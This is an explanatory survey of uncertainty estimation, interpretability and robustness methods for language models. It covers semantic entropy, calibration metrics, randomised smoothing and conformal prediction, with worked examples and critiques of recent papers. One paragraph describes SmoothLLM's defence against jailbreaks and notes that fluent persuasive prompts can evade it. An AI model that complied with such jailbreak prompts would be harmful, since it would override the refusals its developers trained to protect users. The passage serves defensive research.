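# Methods that serve more than one of uncertainty estimation, interpretability and robustness in language models

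## What do uncertainty, interpretability and robustness mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, a sampling program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A user can't tell from this procedure whether the answer is right, what computation led to it, or whether a slightly different question would have produced a different answer. Uncertainty estimation, interpretability and robustness are the research areas that address these gaps.

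*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Which team does Messi play for?" A model whose training text ends before 2023 may put more probability on Paris Saint-Germain than on Inter Miami, the club Messi joined that year. Uncertainty estimation tries to put a number on how likely the answer "Paris Saint-Germain" is to be wrong. Interpretability is about what inside the network produced the answer, which might be a stored link between player and club or something cruder, such as how often the two names occur together. Robustness is about whether the answer stays the same when a user misspells the name or shortens the question, and whether it stays right after the facts change. A model can do well in some of these respects and badly in others. For example, it may give Paris Saint-Germain for every rewording, with high probability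 and through a mechanism that researchers can trace from end to end, even though the answer is wrong.

The grouping of these areas under "reliable" or "trustworthy" AI is fairly loose. Yang and colleagues define reliability as performing accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions, and they treat transparency separately, as part of responsibility. Their survey tabulates fifteen earlier surveys, none of which gives considerable space to all three of uncertainty, distribution shift and explainability (their word for interpretability), though they warn that the table is based on abstracts and dedicated sections. The shared label is not evidence that anyone has tried a method from one area on the problems of another.

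### From token probabilities to confidence

Suppose the model gives "Inter" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of its answer and, once "Inter" is in place, gives "Miami" 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write the general rule as a product over the tokens sᵢ of an answer s to a question x:

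p(s | x) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

This product is the simplest confidence score, but it has known faults. Long answers get small products because they have more factors, so researchers often normalise by length. More seriously, the product measures how probable the text is, not how likely it is to be true. Yang and colleagues note that the probabilities reflect what is plausible under the training data, and that later training on human preferences can make them a worse guide.

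Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers:

H = −∑ p(s | x) log₂ p(s | x)

Two answers at 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.47 bits. Entropy describes the whole distribution of answers to a question, while the product above describes one particular answer. If the sampler draws the answer with probability 0.1, the entropy is still low, but confidence in that answer is low too. The entropy formula also counts "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" as different answers. Semantic entropy fixes this by first grouping answers with the same meaning.

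Both quantities can serve as an uncertainty estimate, which is any number meant to show how likely an answer is to be wrong. Confidence is the opposite of uncertainty. Correctness is whether the answer is right, which also has to be judged somehow. Liu and colleagues list human annotators, other language models acting as judges, and word overlap with a reference answer as common choices, and warn that the choice profoundly affects an experiment's conclusions.

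### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. When a calibrated model attaches 0.9 to a large batch of answers, about nine in ten of them are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = ∑ᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

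Here |Bᵢ| is the number of answers in bin i, acc(Bᵢ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bᵢ) is their mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

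A useless score can also have a low ECE. Of the 200 answers above, 130 are right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 would bring the ECE to zero, but the score would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this separation as the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With right answers as the positive cases, the example has 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and ties in 4,500, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 lowers it to 0.5. Correcting the overconfident 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.55, because the order of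 the answers doesn't change.

The same thing happens with real models. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number fitted on separate data. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, the ECE fell from 0.539 to 0.016 and the AUROC stayed at 0.617. Temperature scaling does not reliably improve calibration, however. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, it raised the ECE from 0.197 to 0.437.

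Which property matters depends on the use. Selective answering, where a system answers only when its uncertainty is low, needs a good ranking of answers by confidence. In the worked example, a system that answers only at confidence 0.9 answers 50% of the questions and gets 70% of those right, compared with 65% if it answers everything. A doctor who uses a "90% likely" estimate to weigh a treatment needs calibration.

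### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

The question about Messi is also ambiguous, because "team" could mean his club or the Argentine national side. A model with up-to-date knowledge of both might still split its probability between them, and no further fact about Messi would settle which one the user meant.

Researchers call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove *epistemic*, and uncertainty that lies in the task itself *aleatoric*. Yang and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the standard example of a fair coin, where no amount of data will improve on a forecast of 50%. Ambiguous questions are a central source of aleatoric uncertainty for language models. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not specify the sport or the league. Unlike uncertainty about the coin,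 this uncertainty can be removed, but only if the user supplies the missing detail. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies for an ambiguous question are to ask for clarification or not to answer, while the remedies for missing knowledge are to hedge, use a search tool or use a better model.

A single uncertainty score does not show which remedy applies, and it may not rise when a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12b-Instruct's scores were lower on underspecified questions than on questions it got wrong, because a model can settle on one reading and answer it with apparent confidence. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ambiguity significantly degrades estimators of total uncertainty, among which it counts those that read the network's internal representations. A score can also be too high when the model knows the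 answer, since *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that the model may still produce several valid phrasings of the same fact.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that ambiguity should be measured without looking at answers. Their method has a model list possible clarifications of the question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Across three benchmarks it detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers. The gain is small and the score is still closer to chance than to perfect, but the method also generates 4 to 26 times fewer tokens, which is more impressive. Even a rough signal may be worth having, since *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty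 measure it tested, although some of its predictors must be trained on questions labelled for ambiguity. Abbasli and colleagues are more cautious about separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The methods in their benchmarks did so only partly, because a vague prompt and the randomness of sampling affect both kinds, and they treat the distinction as approximate.

### Looking inside the network

A language model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers to compute the next-token probabilities. Each layer produces a vector for the token, often of several thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. This vector is called a hidden state or an activation. Much of interpretability is working out what these vectors encode.

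A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property of the input or the answer. To build one for correctness, a researcher asks the model a few thousand questions with known answers, saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer for each one, and labels each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to the labels, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in hidden-state space, and moving h along it raises the predicted chance of a right answer.

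Unlike a probe, which finds only properties its builder chose to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a network that represents a hidden state using a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in hidden-state space that responds to a recognisable property, such as a mention of football. A basic SAE computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs the hidden state as ĥ = Vf + d. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ∑fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. SAEs have so many features because layers appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and names it, though the name is a hypothesis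 about what the feature represents.

Neither tool shows by itself that the network *uses* what the tool finds. For instance, if hard questions cluster in a few subjects, a probe for correctness may have learned to recognise the subject instead. Yang and colleagues describe a case of this kind from work on grammar. Probes seemed to recover sentence structure from hidden states, until Maudslay and Cotterell tested them on grammatical but meaningless sentences and found that information about structure and meaning was entangled.

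The stronger test is to intervene while the model is running, either by adding a multiple of the direction w to the hidden state or by removing the hidden state's component along w. If the answer changes as predicted, and changes much less for a random direction of the same length, the direction plays a part in producing the answer. Removal gives better evidence, because adding a large enough multiple of w can disturb the network in ways that never occur in normal use. Yang and colleagues cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions that separate true from false statements and flipped a model's outputs by intervening on them.

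### Shifted inputs and hostile inputs

Robustness also covers two demands. One is good performance under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. The inputs may change while the right answers stay the same, as when users write in slang. The right answer to the same input may also change, as the answer to "Which club does Messi play for?" did when he moved to Miami. Nobody makes these changes in order to cause errors, and average performance on the new data is a reasonable measure of robustness to them.

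An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to cause an error. Here the average says little. A model that answers correctly on 98 of 100 rewordings of a question looks dependable until someone searches for the other two. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs or hidden states so that it keeps its behaviour under them. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

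min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where L is the model's error on input x with right answer y. The inner step finds the worst perturbation δ within a size limit ε, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. One cannot add a small number to a word, so for text the perturbation usually goes into the vectors that represent the tokens. Yang and colleagues report that one such method, FreeLB, improved performance on shifted data in most settings, so the defence against attacks can help with ordinary shift, but a good result on shifted data does not show that a model will withstand an attacker.

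An uncertainty estimate or a probe can fail when inputs change, just as an answer can. Abbasli and colleagues report that the AUROC of confidence scores was 15 to 22% lower on Natural Questions than on more familiar benchmarks, and they attribute the drop to domain shift, though I would not rely on that figure.

Their tables show less uniform results. With the same simple prompting, Mistral-7B scored 0.621 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 0.633 on Natural Questions. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and ambiguity, so shift is only one possible cause where scores did fall.

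### How one method can serve several goals

The same measurement can sometimes be used to assess both robustness and uncertainty. If a researcher rewords the question about Messi ten times and gets four different answers, the disagreement is direct evidence that the model is sensitive to wording. It may also be a sign that any one of the answers is likely to be wrong, but this has to be tested separately on questions with known answers. The test has to include questions that the model consistently gets wrong, because a model that outputs Paris Saint-Germain all ten times is wrong but shows no disagreement.

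In other cases, a tool from one area is used in another. Probes come from interpretability, but a probe that predicts wrong answers is an uncertainty estimate. The evidence has to meet the standards of the area where the tool is used, so the probe should beat existing low-compute uncertainty scores on questions unlike those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues, who cover work up to May 2025, thought it unclear whether any advanced uncertainty method robustly beats one such score, plain entropy from token probabilities, when the model gets no worked examples. A probe that did better would count as an advance in interpretability only if an intervention showed that the model uses the signal the probe detects.

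The most ambitious claim is that one change in training improves two properties, for example that adversarial training makes a network harder to fool and its features easier to read. To support it, researchers need to compare two networks that differ only in that change, since otherwise the extra training alone might explain the gain. They need to measure both properties on each network, because improving one can worsen the other. They also need to report accuracy, because an overconfident model that becomes right more often will have a lower ECE even if its confidence scores have not changed.

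## What do repeated answers reveal about uncertainty and robustness?

Because sampling is random, a model asked the same question ten times may give several different answers. A researcher can use the spread of those answers to estimate uncertainty without access to the network's internals or questions with known answers. Between repeats, the researcher can change the random seed (the number that determines the sampler's random choices) or the wording of the question, as in the Messi example.

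### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aim to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different seed could have produced a different answer. In one of their examples, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, a model that confabulates sometimes names the correct protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names G12D.

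The method starts by having the model answer the question several times, typically ten, at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the divisor that temperature scaling adjusts. Raising it evens out the token probabilities, so the answers vary more. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

A program then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. It takes the answers one at a time and adds each to an existing group if the answer and a member of that group entail each other, which a second language model checks. Otherwise, it starts a new group. "It targets KRAS G12C" entails "It targets a KRAS mutation", but not the other way round, so these two answers go into different groups.

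The last step is to take the entropy of the groups. If nₖ of the N answers fall into group k, the group's estimated probability is pₖ = nₖ / N, and

H = −∑ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose seven of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm, and 0.80 nats is about 1.16 bits. For ten answers, the entropy ranges from zero, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning.

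*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) misprints the formula for this calculation, dividing each count by the number of groups instead of the number of samples. In the example, the printed formula would give "probabilities" of 7/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and an impossible entropy of −1.34. The paper's text correctly describes each probability as the fraction of answers in that group.

The simpler version counts the answers in each group. The other adds up the probabilities the model gave those answers, so it needs access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

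Tests of semantic entropy covered six open models and five question sets (trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and arithmetic word problems). Across the 30 combinations, its average AUROC for identifying wrong answers was 0.790. Plain entropy, without the grouping, scored 0.691. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True", scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687. Semantic entropy's considerable lead may be smaller for current models, because all six tested models date from 2023 and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

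The grouping step can also go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program put the year and the full date in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and plain entropy did not flag one. Whether the difference matters depends on why someone is asking, which an entailment test does not take into account.

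Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

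Ten samples also give a fairly rough estimate. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, all ten samples will match that answer with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the estimated entropy will then be zero. More samples would help, but Kossen and colleagues already consider a five- to tenfold increase in computation a major obstacle to practical use, so they train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state.

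*Self-consistency*, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2023), samples several chains of reasoning from a model and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The share of samples that agree with this answer can serve as a confidence score, which would be 0.7 in the sotorasib example. The score does not depend on how the other samples are distributed. Ten samples split into groups of 7 and 3 score 0.7, as do ten split into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but the entropy is 0.61 nats in the first case and 0.94 nats in the second.

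### Changing the question instead of the seed

Semantic entropy is computed from repeated answers to one wording of a question, so it cannot detect an answer that depends on the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* uses the question "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and rewordings such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Suppose a model always answers the first version correctly, with Henry Campbell-Bannerman, and always answers the second with H. H. Asquith. The semantic entropy is zero for each version, even though the second answer is wrong.

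*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) samples several answers to each of several paraphrases of a question, then averages the results to estimate how the model's answers are distributed for the question's meaning, with every wording counting equally. *SPUQ* (2024) varies both the temperature and the prompt. It either paraphrases the prompt with one call to a language model or adds text before or after it, then combines the outputs into a confidence score.

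A standard identity shows what the pooled spread contains. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of answers to wording i, and let Q̄ be the average over n wordings. Then

H(Q̄) = (1/n) ∑ H(Qᵢ) + (1/n) ∑ KL(Qᵢ ‖ Q̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term is the average entropy within a wording, which comes from random sampling. The second is the disagreement between wordings, which is a measure of sensitivity to the input. In the Balfour example the first term is zero and the second is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that split evenly between the two names under both wordings would have the same total, but all of it would be in the first term. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar separation for written explanations, by rewording the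 question in one test and relying on the model's own randomness in the other.

Reporting the two terms separately is useful because they have different implications. A large first term means the model has no settled answer even to a fixed prompt. A large second term means the answer depends partly on the user's choice of words, which drawing more samples from one wording would never reveal.

All of this assumes that the paraphrases preserve the question's meaning. If a question is ambiguous, two paraphrases may express different readings of it, and the answers will then differ because the questions do. Some questions have no usable paraphrases. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), another method based on paraphrases, dropped items from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU that had no self-contained meaning, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", along with purely symbolic mathematics. Its MMLU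 results therefore apply to clearly worded, self-contained questions, on which paraphrasing is likely to work best.

Paraphrases can also change a confidence score when the answer stays the same. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, report that equivalent wordings can shift confidence substantially, even for methods with formal guarantees. They average over paraphrases within conformal prediction, a procedure that outputs a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate.

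### From a vote to a guarantee

Agreement among a handful of paraphrases is little evidence that the answer would hold for untested ones. For some kinds of change, randomised smoothing can cover the untested cases. It adds random noise to the input many times, takes a vote among the resulting answers, and uses the share of votes to guarantee that no small enough change to the input would alter the majority answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard result for image classifiers.

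Take any classifier f and an input x made of numbers. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common class. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The result of the vote then cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length is ordinary Euclidean distance. With two classes p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula reduces to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). A vote share of 0.9 certifies a radius of 1.28σ, and a share of 0.6 certifies only 0.25σ.

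Moving the input by a distance r moves its noisy copies by the same distance. For the worst-case classifier, this lowers the top class's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This probability reaches one half, where a two-class vote would flip, exactly when r = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula links the two goals, since a more decisive vote gives a larger radius. But p_A measures agreement under noise, not the chance of being right, so an incorrect class with 90% of the votes gets the same radius as a correct one. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to a single run of f. It needs many more samples than semantic entropy because p_A has to be estimated from the votes. After ten unanimous votes, we can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least 0.74, which certifies a radius of only 0.65σ.

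For text, the noise can be added to the word vectors, as in adversarial training. The radius is then a distance between vectors, and replacing one word with a synonym may exceed it. Discrete versions therefore randomise the words themselves and count how many the attacker may replace. One such method, RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2021), hides a random selection of words before each vote.

The basic argument is simple. Suppose a question has n words, each vote uses a random k of them, and an attacker replaces d words. A vote can change only if it includes a replaced word, and the probability of that is

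Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. A two-class vote is safe as long as p_A − Δ is above one half. With n = 20 and k = 4, Δ is 0.20 for one replaced word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. A vote share of 0.9 thus certifies the answer against any two replacements, and a share of 0.6 certifies nothing. The price is that the model sees only a fifth of the question each time, which is harsh for anything that depends on every word. There is a further problem that has no counterpart in small image noise. The guarantee covers *all* replacements of two words, including those that change the right answer, such as swapping "before" for "after", and there a stable answer is a mistake.

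Chatbots produce free text instead of a class, so a voting method has to define what the votes are about. *SmoothLLM* (Robey et al., 2023) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. It randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model complies. Its guarantee assumes that an attack fails once a few characters change. This is plausible for the gibberish strings that automated attacks produced at the time, but a persuasive request in ordinary prose can still work after a few typos.

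### Do fragile and overconfident answers share one cause?

Two papers from 2026 propose that overconfidence and sensitivity to small input changes are parts of one problem. If they were right, a single measurement might detect both.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from a sensible idea, which is that a model whose answer changes easily ought to show high uncertainty. Their score is

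SUA(x) = S(x) − λ H(x)

Here S(x) is the average distance between the model's distribution of answers to x and its distributions for randomly perturbed versions of x, H(x) is the entropy of its answers to x, and λ is a weight that defaults to 1. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02. The score is 0.32, so the answer is less stable than the model's confidence suggests.

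According to the paper's main theorem, the score bounds the worst-case risk over all perturbations up to a fixed size. The proof first derives a bound using the largest shift in the model's answers over those perturbations, then replaces that shift with S, the average shift. Because an average is never more than the maximum, the resulting value can fall below the risk it is supposed to bound. The paper notes elsewhere that S is a lower bound on the maximum.

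The theorem fails in a small example. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 1. Of 100 nearby inputs, 99 leave this unchanged and one brings the model to an even split between two answers. If distance is half the summed absolute difference between distributions, the largest shift is 0.5 and the average is 0.005. The worst-case risk is 0.5, but the theorem would cap it at 0.005. The proof also wrongly reverses the inequality when it replaces one entropy term with λH, and it drops a term added to balance a subtraction.

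The paper defines risk as the expected loss when the "true" answer is drawn from the model's own distribution. A model that is certain of a wrong answer therefore has zero risk, so the theorem could not be used to draw conclusions about factual errors even if its proof were repaired.

The score has a similar weakness. An answer that is wrong, confident and unaffected by perturbation has S = 0 and H = 0, so its score is 0, which Hiremath and Hiremath describe as ideal. If the system declines to answer only when the score is high, it will also answer questions on which the model is guessing, because high entropy lowers the score. Hiremath and Hiremath recognise this case and suggest a separate entropy threshold for it, which rather weakens the claim that one score covers both failures.

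The paper also reports experimental results, such as an AUROC of 0.741 for predicting errors in question answering, against 0.658 for self-consistency. But it doesn't name the language model or the datasets, and it provides no code for the experiments. Nothing in the paper confirms that anyone ran them, so the results shouldn't count as evidence until someone reproduces them.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, offer a more careful proposal and do identify their models. They borrow from quantum mechanics, where the uncertainty principle limits how narrowly a particle's position and momentum can both be determined. In place of position they put x, the input's component along some direction, and in place of momentum they put an operator p that takes the rate of change along that direction. They weight inputs by squared error so that difficult ones count most.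 Writing Δp for the spread of p, and Δm for the smallest spread of any combination x + λp, they obtain

Δm × Δp ≥ 1/2

They interpret a small Δm as sharp discrimination between difficult cases and a large Δp as sensitivity to perturbation. A network can't have both spreads very small, so on this interpretation a classifier that becomes very sharp must also become sensitive to perturbation.

The inequality is correct, but it is the classical Robertson–Schrödinger relation, as the paper acknowledges. It holds for any suitably smooth function with finite spreads, whether or not a neural network produced it. The link to fragility depends on a less secure interpretation, because part of Δp comes from how steeply the weighting changes between inputs. A lower limit on Δp is therefore not a lower limit on the spread of the network's own error gradients.

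The account of hallucination is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues place fragile image classifiers close to the limit and hallucinating language models far from it, with both spreads large or uncontrolled. A lower bound on a product does not constrain a system far above the bound, so the principle does not explain why such a system would hallucinate. The account also places the two failures at opposite extremes, which falls well short of showing that they share a cause.

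For their language experiments, Zhang and colleagues compute a score from the prompt alone, before the model generates an answer. The score is the absolute cosine between the vectors representing the prompt and the gradient of the model's prediction loss on that prompt, and a low value is supposed to signal a risk of hallucination. They tested it on one 7-billion-parameter model with 500 undergraduate mathematics problems, and five other language models judged the answers. The AUROC was 0.694, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.79. A much simpler score, the margin between the model's raw scores for competing tokens, reached 0.685. The loss on the prompt had an AUROC of 0.351, or 0.649 with its direction reversed. The new score may well be useful as a warning that takes little compute, but an advantage of 0.009 with intervals this wide is no evidence for the theory behind it.

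The image experiments test the theory more directly because they intervene in training. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers while masking the pixels where input and gradient were most strongly coupled. One network kept 77% accuracy under two standard attacks, but an attack that optimised a different loss reduced its accuracy to 1.3%. An attacker would choose the most effective attack, so the network was hardly robust. Adding a penalty on the network's raw scores raised its lowest accuracy under attack to 37%, still below the 42% of a conventional adversarial training method. None of the experiments measured fragility and hallucination in the same model, which is the test most needed to support a claim that they share a mechanism.

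### Answers that are stable and wrong

The most serious objection to repeated sampling is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chen, Da and colleagues argue that mainstream uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters, while graph methods connect answers by similarity and estimate how many groups they form. Both score how the answers relate to each other, without checking whether any of them is true. The paper's slides give the example of a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all three of its answers.

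They extend the argument to P(True), with less success. Their evidence is a plot in which hidden states for high and low P(True) scores form separate clusters. But the network computes P(True) from its hidden states, so one would expect some separation whether or not the score tracks the truth.

More worryingly, Chen and colleagues found that some methods largely disagree about which questions are most uncertain. Using Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. They then compared pairs of lists by dividing the number of questions on both by the number on either. This overlap was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), while two random lists would average about 0.05. It was only 0.13 for semantic entropy and a graph method, even though both work from the same kind of evidence. These methods can't all be measuring one underlying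 quantity well. They might still catch different errors, in which case combining them would help, but we can't tell from the overlap alone.

Chen and colleagues also object that the scores depend on settings with no external justification, such as the number of samples, the entailment threshold and the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, all samples become identical and the AUROC of any sampling method falls towards 0.5. They want researchers to report performance over a range of settings instead of at the best one.

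Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty measure does not protect users if it reports high confidence when the model has firmly learned something false. They are right, since a hospital has no use for an accurate measure of a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Such a measure could be defended on the grounds that uncertainty is about what the model believes. Chen and colleagues accept that this is of interest to researchers, but they point out that the field already scores its methods against correct answers.

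Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, and they state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example after learning a common misconception. They still scored it against all wrong answers, including stable ones that the model repeats across samples, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.790. That figure limits how common stable errors can have been. If a share s of the wrong answers have an entropy of zero, they can at best tie with right answers, and a tie counts half, so the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − s/2. An average of 0.79 means that s was at most about 42%, so most of these models' errors varied from sample to sample.

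This reply supports using the method as a filter, but not as a safeguard. Chen and colleagues point out that a high average can come from easy cases, and propose counting how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Under that rule, semantic entropy would catch no perfectly stable errors, because a threshold low enough to flag an entropy of zero flags every answer. The 42% ceiling also comes from models released in 2023. If newer models no longer make most of the arbitrary errors, a larger share of their remaining errors could be stable, and the method would become less useful as models improved.

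Rewording the question exposes some of these errors, because an error that survives every change of seed may still depend on a particular phrase, as in the Balfour example. But a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer under any wording, so detecting the error takes information from outside the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues recommend classifiers trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong. However, Farquhar and colleagues tested a hidden-state classifier of this kind, and it performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

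## Can uncertainty estimates keep their guarantees when inputs change?

Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to measure a model's errors. It guarantees how often its sets of answers will contain the right one, whereas randomised smoothing's guarantee covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only while new questions resemble those used to measure the errors.

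### From 99 questions to a threshold

The method works with any model that assigns a probability to each possible answer, so multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. A researcher first picks a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output poorly. A common choice is one minus the probability the model assigns to that answer.

Next, the researcher runs the model on n calibration questions and records the score of the *right* answer to each one. For an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

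k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For each new question, the method outputs every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70, so the set keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. When asked for Messi's club, a model trained on old text might give Paris Saint-Germain 0.55, Inter Miami 0.35, Barcelona 0.06 and Real Madrid 0.04. The set then contains Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami, so it includes the right answer, Inter Miami, even though the model's first choice is wrong. The size of the set is also an uncertainty estimate, because more answers pass the threshold when the model spreads its probability widely.

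If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The set contains the right answer when that rank is 90 or lower, so using the 90th calibration score as the cutoff gives 90% coverage. A poor model reaches the same coverage with larger sets. At a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine calibration questions. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only a set of every possible answer is certain to reach 90% coverage.

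### What the guarantee says about one question

In symbols, the guarantee is

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and its condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. Drawing all of them at random from one pool satisfies this. Calibrating on last year's questions and then answering this year's usually does not.

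The probability is an average over many draws of both the calibration questions and the new question, so the coverage of a particular threshold can be higher or lower. If the questions are independent draws and no scores tie, the coverage of a threshold based on 99 calibration questions varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 87% coverage would not be unusual.

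The guarantee is even weaker for a single question. With the score above, a set contains the right answer exactly when the model gives that answer enough probability, so the misses fall on the questions that are hardest for the model. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured this on the averaged output of four language models. In the tenth of questions where the right answer got the least probability, the sets contained it only 13% of the time. Coverage was almost complete on the rest, which brought the average to 90%. A user can't tell which group a question belongs to without knowing its answer. Hu and Su cite a 2021 proof by Barber and colleagues that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each kind of input without making assumptions about the data.

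### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose half the calibration questions are about geography and half about law, and the threshold gives 98% coverage on geography and 82% on law. Overall coverage is 90%. If 80% of the questions after deployment are about law, coverage falls to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%. If they are all about geography, coverage rises to 98%, and the sets are larger than they need to be.

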